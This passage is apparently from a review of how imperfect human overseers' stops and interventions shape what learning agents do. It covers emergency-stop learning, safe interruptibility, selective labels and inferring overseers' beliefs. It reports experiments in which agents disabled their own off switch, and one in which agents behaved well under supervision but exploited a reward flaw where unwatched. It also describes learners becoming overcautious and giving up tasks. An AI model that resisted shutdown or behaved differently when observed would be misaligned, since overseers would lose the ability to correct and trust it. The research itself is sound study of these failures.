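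The overseer who stops both routes makes more mistakes but does not change the robot's choice. If the robot tries the two routes equally often, this overseer's false-positive rate is 60%, compared with 30% for the overseer who stops only the short route. The overseer who stops only the short route changes the robot's choice once they stop it more than 40% of the time.

The robot may also be able to stay where it is. An overseer can't stop a robot that isn't doing anything, so an error that affects both routes equally is still systematic when compared with inaction. If the overseer stops the robot 90% of the time on either route, the short route is worth −1, and a robot that earns 0 by staying put will do so. If a stop also cancels the delivery, staying put becomes the best option at a lower stop rate, about 44%. At a 60% stop rate, for example, the short route is then worth 0.4 × 8 − 6 =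 −2.8.

An overseer that consistently rejects some correct behavior doesn't always do much damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with checkers that made consistent mistakes. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had effects similar to random noise. Consistently accepting some wrong answers was worse, and sometimes made performance stall at a low level or collapse.

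One possible reason is that a model can often put a correct answer in another form that the checker accepts without losing anything, whereas the delivery robot's only alternative is a worse route. If so, systematic false positives should do the most damage where the overseer objects to the useful part of a behaviour, as with a driver who dislikes merging, and less where the overseer objects to one of several equally good ways of doing it.

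### Avoiding stops without doing the task

Even an overseer who never makes a mistake may give the learner too little information. Pronovost and colleagues studied learners that receive only emergency stops. A policy's rate of stops is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so the policies with the fewest stops form a flat face on the geometric shape that represents all possible policies.

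The size of this face depends on what the overseer objects to. If the overseer stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If the overseer objects to a single bad action in a single situation, a huge number of policies avoid all stops, including many useless ones. The team measures how *informative* an overseer is by the largest gap in true reward between two policies on the face; when the gap is small, avoiding stops is enough to do the task well.

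A learner needs some way of choosing among the policies that remain. In this analysis, RLIF has no preference among them except for varied behaviour. The team's own method, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), starts from an existing policy π₀, usually one that has learned from demonstrations, and tries to stay close to it. It maximises the discounted sum over time of

−φ(s, a) − ω·D(π, π₀),

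where φ(s, a) is the probability that the overseer stops action a in situation s, D measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of π₀, and ω sets the weight of that difference. If ω is very small and a policy with no stops exists, RIFT in effect rules out every action that leads to a stop, and then favours actions to which π₀ gave a high probability.

RIFT therefore depends on a useful starting policy. To test this, the team started RIFT from a policy that had learned only from stops and succeeded in nearly half its attempts. RIFT barely changed the policy's performance, because the policy contained no information about the task beyond what the stops already provided. The team also proved that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies can be right for every possible task.

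Most of the detailed tests used a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. To simulate the overseer, the team trained an expert policy on the true reward and stopped the learner whenever its action was worse than the expert's by more than a set amount. They then added random false positives and measured how often the trained learner landed successfully without the overseer. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

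| Share of flawless episodes that the overseer stopped | RIFT success rate | RLIF success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.66 ± 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.58 ± 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.38 ± 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.61 ± 0.17 | 0.59 ± 0.24 |

RIFT's performance fell only slightly until the overseer was stopping nearly every good landing. RLIF did worse than RIFT even without false positives, and its results were too noisy to show a clear trend. It scored about the same when the overseer stopped 90% of flawless episodes as when the overseer stopped none.

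These rates sound absurdly high, but small errors add up over a long episode. If the overseer wrongly stops each acceptable step with probability p, the chance of at least one false stop in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

An overseer with a false-stop rate of 1% per step halts about 95% of flawless 300-step episodes. At that length, the 80% row corresponds to about 0.5% per step and the 99% row to about 1.5%. An overseer who judges a robot many times a second could easily make errors at these rates.

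Missed stops did less harm than false stops. RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time when the overseer missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop. The rates of missed and false stops aren't directly comparable, since the team counted misses per step and false stops per episode. A miss only weakens the average penalty, as the factor 1 − α − β predicts, while a false stop also ends the episode, so the learner never sees what would have come next.

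Late stops also harmed RLIF. When the team delayed each stop by 64 steps, RLIF's success rate fell from 0.62 to 0.02, while RIFT's stayed at 0.99.

### When the overseer objects to good behaviour

The false positives in the table were random. The team also tested systematic ones, with an overseer who stopped the lander when it descended too fast for its height. In the basic test, the speed limit was loose enough that the expert policy never broke it. RLIF stayed away from the ground, as described earlier, while RIFT landed.

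The team then tightened the limit until the overseer objected to some or all of the descent speeds the expert normally used in good landings. This broke the assumption in RLIF's theoretical guarantee that the overseer never objects to the expert's own behaviour. RLIF again avoided the ground. RIFT came down more slowly than either the expert or its starting policy ever had, and sometimes circled back to try again after a failed first attempt.

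Overcautious supervision led one learner to give up the task and the other to do it more slowly. Either kind of caution would have satisfied the overseer. RIFT's result depended on the overseer accepting a slower way to land, and on a starting policy that already favoured landing. If the overseer had objected to every landing, the learner could have avoided stops only by not landing.

Another experiment shows that a learner can become cautious without any penalty. When the overseer stops an episode, engineers must treat the stop either as final, meaning that nothing of value could have followed, or as an interruption, in which case they credit the learner with the reward it would probably have gone on to earn. If the penalty is e, the discount on future rewards is γ and the estimated value of the next situation is V, the last step is worth −e when the stop is treated as final and −e + γV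 when it is treated as an interruption.

The team set the penalty to zero, recorded each stop as final and started from an existing policy. The policy learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, although with no penalty it should have stayed as it was. If the rest of an episode is worth 20 points, recording a stop as final takes away nearly all of them, whatever the official penalty. The small electric car in *Learning to Drive in a Day* learned to avoid takeovers in much the same way, since each one ended its chance to earn more reward. Recording a stop as final is especially misleading when the stop is a false positive, because the learner's action would have led to a good outcome.

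The team simulated every overseer in these experiments with a program because it is hard to control exactly when people step in. The experiments tested random slips, delays and misconceptions one at a time, but real overseers are likely to combine them.

### Learning nothing from a stop

Some researchers have looked for ways to let an overseer stop the learner without changing what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get more reward by going outside to fetch them. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it out of the rain. The robot gets no reward from those trips, so the person unintentionally gives it more reason to stay inside, even on dry days.

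They called a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Two standard algorithms differ on this point. Both keep an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation, and update it after every step:

- **Q-learning** adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the *best* action available next.
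- **Sarsa** adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the action the learner *actually* takes next.

If a person forces the next action, that action affects Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong give a small example in which each future reward counts half as much as the one before. The agent can stay in one place and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total, or move somewhere that pays 1 per step, which is worth 2. There, a person sometimes forces it to take an action that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and stays, while Q-learning learns the value without interruptions and moves. Sarsa also becomes safe if its update uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

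A learner like this loses some time to a false positive but learns nothing false from it, and it learns nothing from a correct stop either. If the reward favours a harmful action, the learner will keep trying it and the overseer will have to keep stopping it. The protection applies only to the forced action. If the overseer attaches a penalty to the stop, Q-learning learns from it as from any other reward.

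The proof also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation. An overseer who always blocked the same merge would prevent that. Orseau and Armstrong solve this by having the system obey the stop button only some of the time at first, with a probability that rises towards 1. It would be hard to accept a car that sometimes ignored the stop button with people in front of it.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where something changes the learner's chosen action. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa like the repaired one ignore such changes. Standard Sarsa accounts for possible later changes, but not for a change to the action it is choosing now. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep whatever earns the most reward, adapt fully. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover learners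 that store a separate value for every situation and action, and don't directly extend to large neural networks.

In their main experiment, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could exploit a flaw in the reward in either place. If it chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and cancelled the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both places, and the supervisor kept catching it. Standard Sarsa chose the simulation, where the task was unsupervised. Evolution strategies adapted fully to the supervisor. In all 100 training runs, they behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. A learner that adapts this closely to its overseer would presumably also adapt to the overseer's mistakes, avoiding harmless actions that the overseer dislikes and taking harmful ones that the overseer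 misses.

Ignoring every change to its actions can also hurt a learner's performance. In one test, an agent could press a button to disable its own off switch. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random and it had trouble reaching its goal. Agents trained with Q-learning drank the whisky but didn't disable the off switch, while those trained with standard Sarsa or evolution strategies did the opposite.

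Engineers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action to log. If they log the action the agent intended, Q-learning treats the stumbling that follows the whisky as a consequence of that choice and learns to avoid drinking. If they log the action the agent was made to take, Q-learning ignores the interference. The same choice arises when a driver overrides a car's harmless merge by braking. If the log pairs the intended merge with the braking that followed, Q-learning learns that merging leads to delay. If the log lists braking as the action taken, the estimate for merging stays the same.

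## Why learned caution is slow to correct itself

If an overseer lets a harmful merge go ahead, another driver brakes hard or the cars touch, and everyone can see that the overseer was wrong. But the car stays in its lane and nothing happens whether the overseer stops a harmful merge or a harmless one, so the overseer can't tell from the road afterwards whether the stop was needed.

Some missed harms are hard to see too. For example, a chatbot may give bad medical advice to someone who never comes back to complain.

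### How one wrong belief spreads

Suppose a safety driver wrongly believes that a self-driving car needs a 40-metre gap to merge, and brakes whenever it tries a 30-metre one. If the car learns from these interventions, it tries 30-metre gaps less often. The driver never sees such a merge completed, so nothing contradicts the belief. The driver may take the uneventful drives as proof that braking works.

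Engineers may then train an automatic monitor on the driver's decisions, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Blocker. The monitor learns to stop 30-metre merges, and its stops become training data for the next version of the car. To undo the mistake, the engineers would then have to replace the driver with somebody who knows the right distance, correct the monitor, and get the car to try these merges again.

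### Losing eight harmless options in 100

Random errors can also make a learner permanently avoid harmless options. Suppose a learner tries each new option five times and drops it for good if the overseer stops two or more of those tries. The overseer wrongly stops 10% of harmless tries. A harmless option then has a 0.9⁵ = 59.0% chance of no stops and a 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 32.8% chance of exactly one. That leaves an 8.1% chance of two or more, so the learner drops about eight of every 100 harmless options.

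If the overseer catches 90% of harmful tries, only about one harmful option in 2,200 passes the same test. The learner keeps using an option that passes, so the overseer has many more chances to stop it. The learner doesn't try the eight harmless options again, so nobody has a chance to reconsider them.

The earlier result that random error leaves the ranking of actions intact applies to average penalties, and a learner can estimate those only if it keeps trying each action. With 50 tries per option and a limit of 20 stops, the same proportion as in the five-try test, it would lose fewer than one harmless option in a million. If it repeated the five-try test, it would lose 57 of the 100 options after ten rounds.

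If the learner gave every dropped option another five tries, it would lose far fewer harmless options, fewer than one in 100. But it would also retry the harmful ones, and the overseer would miss an average of one harmful action for every two options retried.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses the name *hot stove effect* for a bias in any learner that repeats what has worked. Such a learner keeps choosing an option it overrates and so discovers the mistake, but it avoids an option it underrates, so that error goes uncorrected. Denrell and March found that the bias works especially against risky and unfamiliar options. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes the learner stick with bad options for longer.

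A learner can become biased against an option without giving it up completely, just by sampling it less after bad results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example where payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more samples if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. A first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 on average after the ten new samples, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one. Over many such learners, the average estimate is −0.141, and 59% of them end up with estimates below zero. Each learner averages its data correctly, so the bias comes entirely from how much data it collects. The bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling.

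Even the best possible strategy misses some good options. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2015) describes a hypothetical fox that finds a series of burrows. The fox gains a point if it digs up a rabbit and loses a point if it digs up a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one. The fox starts out thinking the two environments are equally likely, and it can learn which one it is in only by digging.

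In their example, the fox does best to give up once it has met two more badgers than rabbits. In a good environment, the chance that badgers ever outnumber rabbits by one is 1/3, so the chance that they ever do so by two is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11.1%. This matches their finding that, after 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in good environments wrongly believed that theirs was probably bad. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad environments made the opposite mistake.

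A more hopeful strategy would rescue some of those foxes but lower the average payoff. AI developers probably have reason to explore more than a fox does, because a company can use one car's successful merge to train its whole fleet, while a fox doesn't share what it learns.

### Selective labels and apple tasting

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to compare algorithms with judges. A court learns whether a defendant will skip their hearing only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is named for data like this, in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

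Collecting more of the same data doesn't correct learned caution. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied lenders that approve everyone above a fixed score. If the first rule wrongly rejects a group who would have repaid, the data contain none of that group's repayments. The researchers proved that a new cut-off rule can then look like the best available on those data and still reject the group. They recommend rules that keep some randomness, so that everyone has some chance of approval.

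*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) defines a setting in which a learner accepts or rejects items one at a time and gets feedback only on those it accepts, much as a taster has to bite an apple to know if it is good. The learner has to improve while it makes these decisions. An automatic monitor is in the same position, because it gets feedback only on the actions it lets proceed.

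One-sided feedback makes learning slower. When every item comes with a correct label and some rule the learner can use fits them all, a good learner can often limit its mistakes to a fixed number. According to *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, a learner that uses no randomness can still succeed with one-sided feedback, but on some problems its mistakes grow roughly with the square root of the number of items.

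Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, built one of these methods into a program that labels words in text. The program uses a cheap rule for most labels and asks an expert only when a classifier predicts that the expert would disagree with the rule. When the classifier wrongly predicts agreement, nobody checks and it never finds out. The program therefore asks the expert anyway some of the time, with probability

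√((m + 1)/t),

where t is the number of items checked so far and m is the number of mistakes found among them. With three mistakes in 100 checks, the probability is 20%. With three in 10,000 it is 2%. A monitor that followed this rule would release many of its would-be stops at first and fewer later, unless it kept discovering errors.

### Releasing a random share of stops

The payments company Stripe has checked its fraud filter by letting through a random sample of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat explains the method with invented numbers in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. The filter scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe lets a random 5% of those through and waits to see which are fraudulent. Of the 5,000 released payments, 1,000 are legitimate.

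Each released payment represents 20 of the 100,000 that the filter would have blocked, so about 20,000 of those blocks would have been mistakes. Another 890,000 legitimate payments scored below 50. The filter's false-positive rate is therefore about 20,000/910,000, or 2.2%, which nobody could have calculated from the blocked payments alone.

*Inverse-probability weighting* means counting each released case 1/q times, where q was its probability of release. Engineers can use the same weights in training, so that the next model learns from something close to the full range of cases. Manapat describes a fraud model that did much worse than its predecessor, which had blocked payments for a year and so removed them from the training data.

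The share can vary from stop to stop. Stripe releases more payments near the cut-off, where it is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. In one of Manapat's examples, a payment with a score of 55 has a 30% chance of release and one with a score of 65 has a 20% chance, so they get weights of 3.3 and 5. The company can set a monthly budget for the fraud it lets through.

The weights work only if engineers know the real probabilities and none of them is zero. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the second condition often fails with human experts, who may always decide certain cases the same way. Estimating the probabilities afterwards is also risky. In a simulation for *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart emergencies, weights based only on the patients' measured features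 made no difference. The model improved only with the true probabilities, which also depended on a second factor. Deliberately releasing cases at random avoids the guesswork, but only if the overseer doesn't step in again partway through. If a nervous driver cancels some of the released merges, the recorded probabilities are wrong.

The estimates can also be rough when there are few releases. With 5,000 releases, the 20% share of mistaken blocks has a margin of error of about one percentage point. A robot's overseer who made 1,000 stops and released 5% of them would have only 50 cases and a margin of about 11 points.

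### When a release is too dangerous

A company can decide in advance how much money it is prepared to lose to fraudulent payments. But no one should allow a random 5% of the merges that a driver expects to end in a crash, or of an AI agent's attempts to delete a hospital's records.

Medicine has an extreme version of this problem. After a cardiac arrest, doctors and families sometimes withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors had limited treatment or another fatal complication came first. They warn that a model that counts all such cases as failed recoveries mostly learns to predict when doctors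 give up on treatment. Training an AI monitor to treat every stopped action as harmful has the same flaw.

Instead, the team had three to five clinicians read each of these patients' records and estimate the chance that the patient would have recovered. Training a model to agree more closely with these estimates generally made it less accurate on patients whose outcomes were known. This doesn't establish which predictions were better, since the clinicians may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawals. Reviewers of a stopped merge may likewise share the driver's misconception about gaps.

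Expert review works better for text, because a language model can finish an answer without sending it, and a reviewer can then read the answer instead of imagining it. The reviewer may still have to guess whether the answer would have caused harm, since that can depend on what the user would have done next.

In simulation, engineers can let the merge go ahead thousands of times without risk to anyone. Google and Waymo judged their drivers' takeovers this way. But if the engineers who built the simulator also think the car needs 40 metres, the simulated merge may fail because of the same mistake.

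Staged trials use the real car but limit the harm a mistake can do. Engineers could test 30-metre gaps on a closed track, then at low speed in light traffic. A low-speed trial can expose a driver who misjudges how sharply the car responds, though success doesn't prove that the manoeuvre is safe on a motorway. An overseer can also learn more by waiting another second before braking, when that is safe. In medicine, *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* similarly recommends a longer period of observation when the outlook is unclear and the patient would have wanted it.

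Another option is to use disagreement between overseers. Courts in New York City assign bail cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people than others. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* used this to correct for the missing outcomes and got more accurate predictions. A company could assign drives to its safety drivers at random and see what happens when the more relaxed ones let a 30-metre merge continue. This adds no risk beyond what those drivers already accept, but it can't help with merges that every driver stops.

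### When caution fades

A learner may recover on its own if it keeps exploring. A car that is allowed to merge into 35-metre gaps may generalise from its successes and try a 30-metre gap again. Some kinds of training also preserve variety. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that language models' outputs stayed more varied when they trained only on penalised answers than when they trained only on rewarded ones. Penalising one wording makes the alternatives more likely. This is some evidence that penalties don't always narrow behaviour, but a model with more varied outputs won't necessarily return to the answer it was wrongly penalised for.

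In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), language models chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. They explored more after a negative first reward than after a positive one, but they did so by trying the other options. A model that switches away from an option after one bad result learns nothing more about it.

Recovery can be slow even when the evidence is available. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* tested people on options whose payoffs changed over time. When participants saw only the payoff of the option they chose, they picked the better one 44% of the time if an option had been improving and 67% of the time if one had been getting worse. When they saw all the payoffs, the figures were 52% and 64%, which is roughly half the gap.

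An overseer who watches the learner succeed should become less cautious, and many probably do. But Shaheen and colleagues note that beliefs about risk often survive contrary evidence, and that people may attribute a surprising success to something else. A driver who sees one 30-metre merge work might credit a considerate motorist behind.

Overseers may also keep stopping the learner after they are no longer afraid. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, taught volunteers to click a button that cancelled an electric shock whenever a lamp turned blue. They then removed the button and repeatedly showed the blue lamp without a shock until the volunteers' fear faded. When the button came back, people clicked it less than before, but many still clicked. The first of the two experiments had only 20 participants, and none of them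 was supervising a machine. Still, clicking had no downside for the volunteers, and a needless stop often has very little for an overseer.

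## Telling an overseer's mistaken beliefs from the overseer's wishes

A safety driver who brakes for a harmless merge may dislike merging, or may want to merge but wrongly expect a collision. In the first case, the car should learn to stay in its lane. In the second, it should learn to merge, because the driver would want that if they knew the gap was large enough.

Many methods for learning from human feedback assume that the overseer predicts outcomes correctly, so a learner using them can't attribute an intervention to a mistaken belief. Suppose the car's model predicts that the merge would work. If the car assumes the driver knows this too, it can only conclude that the driver doesn't want to merge. Likewise, the delivery robot that gave up its short route would conclude that its overseer preferred the long one.

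### Estimating beliefs and goals together

A learner can instead treat the overseer as someone who chooses sensibly, but on the basis of a picture of the world that may be wrong. It then estimates the picture and the goal together:

1. List the goals the overseer might have and the pictures of the world they might hold.
2. For each combination, work out when an overseer like that would step in.
3. Compare these predictions with what the overseer did, and give more weight to the combinations that predicted it well.
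4. Pursue the most likely goal, using the most accurate picture of the world available instead of the overseer's.

For example, suppose the learner starts with two equally likely explanations for why a driver stops the car from merging. In the first, the driver dislikes merging and stops 90% of merges whatever the gap. In the second, the driver likes merging but thinks the car needs 40 metres, and so stops 90% of merges into shorter gaps and 10% of the rest. A stop at 30 metres is equally likely under both. If the driver then allows a merge into a 50-metre gap, the second explanation becomes nine times as likely as the first.

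A third driver knows that 30 metres is enough but finds close merges unpleasant. This driver stops exactly the same merges as the one with the misconception, so a learner can't tell the two apart from their stops, however many it sees.

### Players who misjudged gravity

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, reduced this ambiguity in two steps. They first watched people do tasks with known goals and estimated the physics under which those people's actions would have made the most sense. They then used that estimate to infer goals in new tasks.

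They assumed that the probability of choosing action a in situation s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γV(s′)].

Here R is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next situation and γ is the discount on future rewards. The expectation uses the person's beliefs about the physics, so s′ is where the person *thinks* the action will lead. In the first stage R is known and those beliefs are unknown, and the reverse is true in the second.

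One known task isn't enough to work out what a person believes from their actions. If they are always heading for the same target, their actions are consistent with a belief that every action leads straight there. The researchers therefore used several targets, and in some tests also assumed that the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

In one simulation, a user moving around a grid misunderstood the controls and might press "left" but move down. Standard *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour, failed to recover the user's goal when it assumed the user understood the controls. It succeeded once the team gave it the user's beliefs, which they had estimated from tasks with known goals. An older method that estimated beliefs and goals at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

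The team also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game, so the team built an assistant that worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slow version and steered it there in the real one. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

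The assistant's success doesn't prove that the players believed the game was slower. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly might have made similar mistakes. The difference matters little to an assistant, but it would matter to engineers deciding whether to correct a safety driver's beliefs or give the driver more time to react.

### Ratings of a coffee robot

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) estimates a person's goals and beliefs together from their ratings of a robot's actions, without first needing tasks with known goals. It assumes that the person imagines how the robot ought to behave, given those goals and beliefs, and rates the robot higher the more closely its actions match.

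The test used a simulated grid with one good square and one bad one. The simulated person was wrong about what the robot's four movement commands did. The table shows how far each method's learned reward was from the true reward, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Person thinks up and down are reversed | Person is wrong about all four directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 12.61 |
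| Older method that also estimates both | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.32 | 28.02 |

With up and down reversed, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of what the person wanted.

Gong and Zhang then recruited people online to rate a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot could carry an umbrella to stay dry, but might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one. Before showing participants how the robot behaved, the researchers asked them how likely it was to spill coffee while using an umbrella and how much they minded it getting wet.

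On a five-point scale, people rated the humanoid's risk of spilling at 3.58 and the wheeled robot's at 2.92, although the experiment's rules made the humanoid less likely to spill. They also cared more about keeping the humanoid dry (3.67 against 2.83). From the ratings alone, the full method correctly inferred that the humanoid group expected more spills and cared more about keeping the robot dry. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that this group cared less.

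Only 12 people in each group gave usable answers, and they rated seven demonstrations. The study tested whether the method put two groups in the right order, which is much easier than working out what one overseer believes.

### Clips that show what happened

A learner needs weaker assumptions if people judge outcomes they can see. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, studied people who choose between two short clips of behaviour. In their model, a person scores each clip as

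r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The r terms are the rewards for what happens in the clip. V(s_T) is the person's guess about how well things will go after the clip ends, and it is the only term that mistaken beliefs affect.

In their example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid. Somebody who wrongly thinks that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer a clip in which it moves left. A learner that assumes correct beliefs concludes that the person values the left edge for its own sake. A learner that uses this formula can put the preference down to V and still find that the person only wants the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy proved that r recovers the person's goals if their choices fit a single, consistent picture of the future, even a false one. (The proof also requires that, in this picture, the end of the clip has no permanent effect on what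 follows.)

Telling an overseer's mistaken beliefs from their wishes can take a lot of data. In one experiment, two simulated people had the same goal, but one thought the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons between clips to get an accurate result on a grid of only 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place, because the person's guesses about what would happen next then cancel out.

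This method works poorly on a live stop, because the driver has to guess nearly everything. Engineers could instead finish the merge in simulation and show the driver two clips that end at the same motorway exit, one with the merge and one without. The method would still fail if the driver judged the decision instead of the result, because a driver who thinks "that was reckless, even though it worked" is still applying the mistaken belief about gaps.

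### Beliefs about what the learner can do

An overseer can understand a driving situation perfectly and still misjudge how well the learner drives. A narrow gap that is safe for a skilled driver may be dangerous for a clumsy one, so the better choice depends on who is driving. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a model of the preference labels used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the model, people judge an action by how well they think the learner would do after taking it.

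If the labeller's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained policy's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of one point could lower that total by up to 100 points. The proof assumes noiseless labels and a policy that stores a separate choice for every situation.

The team then trained an agent on a small grid with cliffs. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and a simulated labeller had a belief about that rate. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 with a labeller who knew this, but only 1.71 with one who thought it moved at random 30% of the time. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.36 with an accurate labeller and −8.45 with one who thought it never did. Too much caution therefore lowered the score more than too much trust in these two comparisons, though this would depend on how bad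 the cliffs were. Accurate beliefs weren't always best. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 3.11 with a labeller who assumed it never did and 1.47 with one who knew the true rate.

The team also tested real people with videos of a simulated car. Some participants first watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips of the car driving legally, one faster and one more cautious. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw neither video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers given with extreme confidence. Shaheen and colleagues' trial with Elfie also found that feedback depends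 on beliefs, in that case beliefs about the ground.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers clips of the learner's current behaviour before asking for judgements. They warn that the clips must be representative, because a developer who hid the learner's failures would be manipulating the labels.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching people can separate their goals from their mistakes without further assumptions. The argument runs as follows:

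1. A person's behaviour is the product of a reward, which says what they want, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all their biases and errors.
2. Suppose an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. More observation then adds nothing.
3. Any reward at all fits this behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into exactly these actions.
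4. Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by choosing the simplest. Here, simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation.
5. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. The person may want nothing and just act this way, may want to do exactly what they do at every moment, or may want the opposite and always fail. Each takes little more to write down than the behaviour itself.
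6. A sensible explanation has to say how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer.
7. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't lead to the sensible explanation. It can't even rule out the exact reverse of a person's goals, since reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds almost no length.

On this argument, a driver who brakes for 30-metre gaps may want to avoid a crash, may want to brake for 30-metre gaps for its own sake, or may want a crash and be very bad at causing one.

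The third step is nearly trivial, and the sixth is the most open to doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it mainly by arguing that human biases are complicated and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of them. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is short.

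They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Assumptions and questions that help

Joint inference assumes that overseers choose well given their beliefs. Gong and Zhang argue that the impossibility result applies only when the planner is unknown. The assumption fixes the planner, which rules out the driver who wants to crash and always fails. But as they acknowledge, more than one combination of goals and beliefs can still fit the data. The driver who misjudges gaps and the driver who dislikes close merges both choose well given their beliefs, so the assumption rules out neither.

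Asking the driver "What did you expect to happen?" could separate a mistaken belief from a wish. If the answer is "We would have hit the van", engineers can test that prediction in a simulator. If it is "Nothing, but I hate cutting in", the driver was expressing a wish, and the car should probably respect it. It is better to ask before the driver sees the result, as Gong and Zhang did with their coffee robot.

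Answers like these still need interpreting. A driver who braked by reflex may invent a reason afterwards, and one worried about blame has a motive to say a crash was coming. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Even so, if a driver predicts a collision at 30 metres but not at 50, the engineers learn something they could not have learned from the stops alone.

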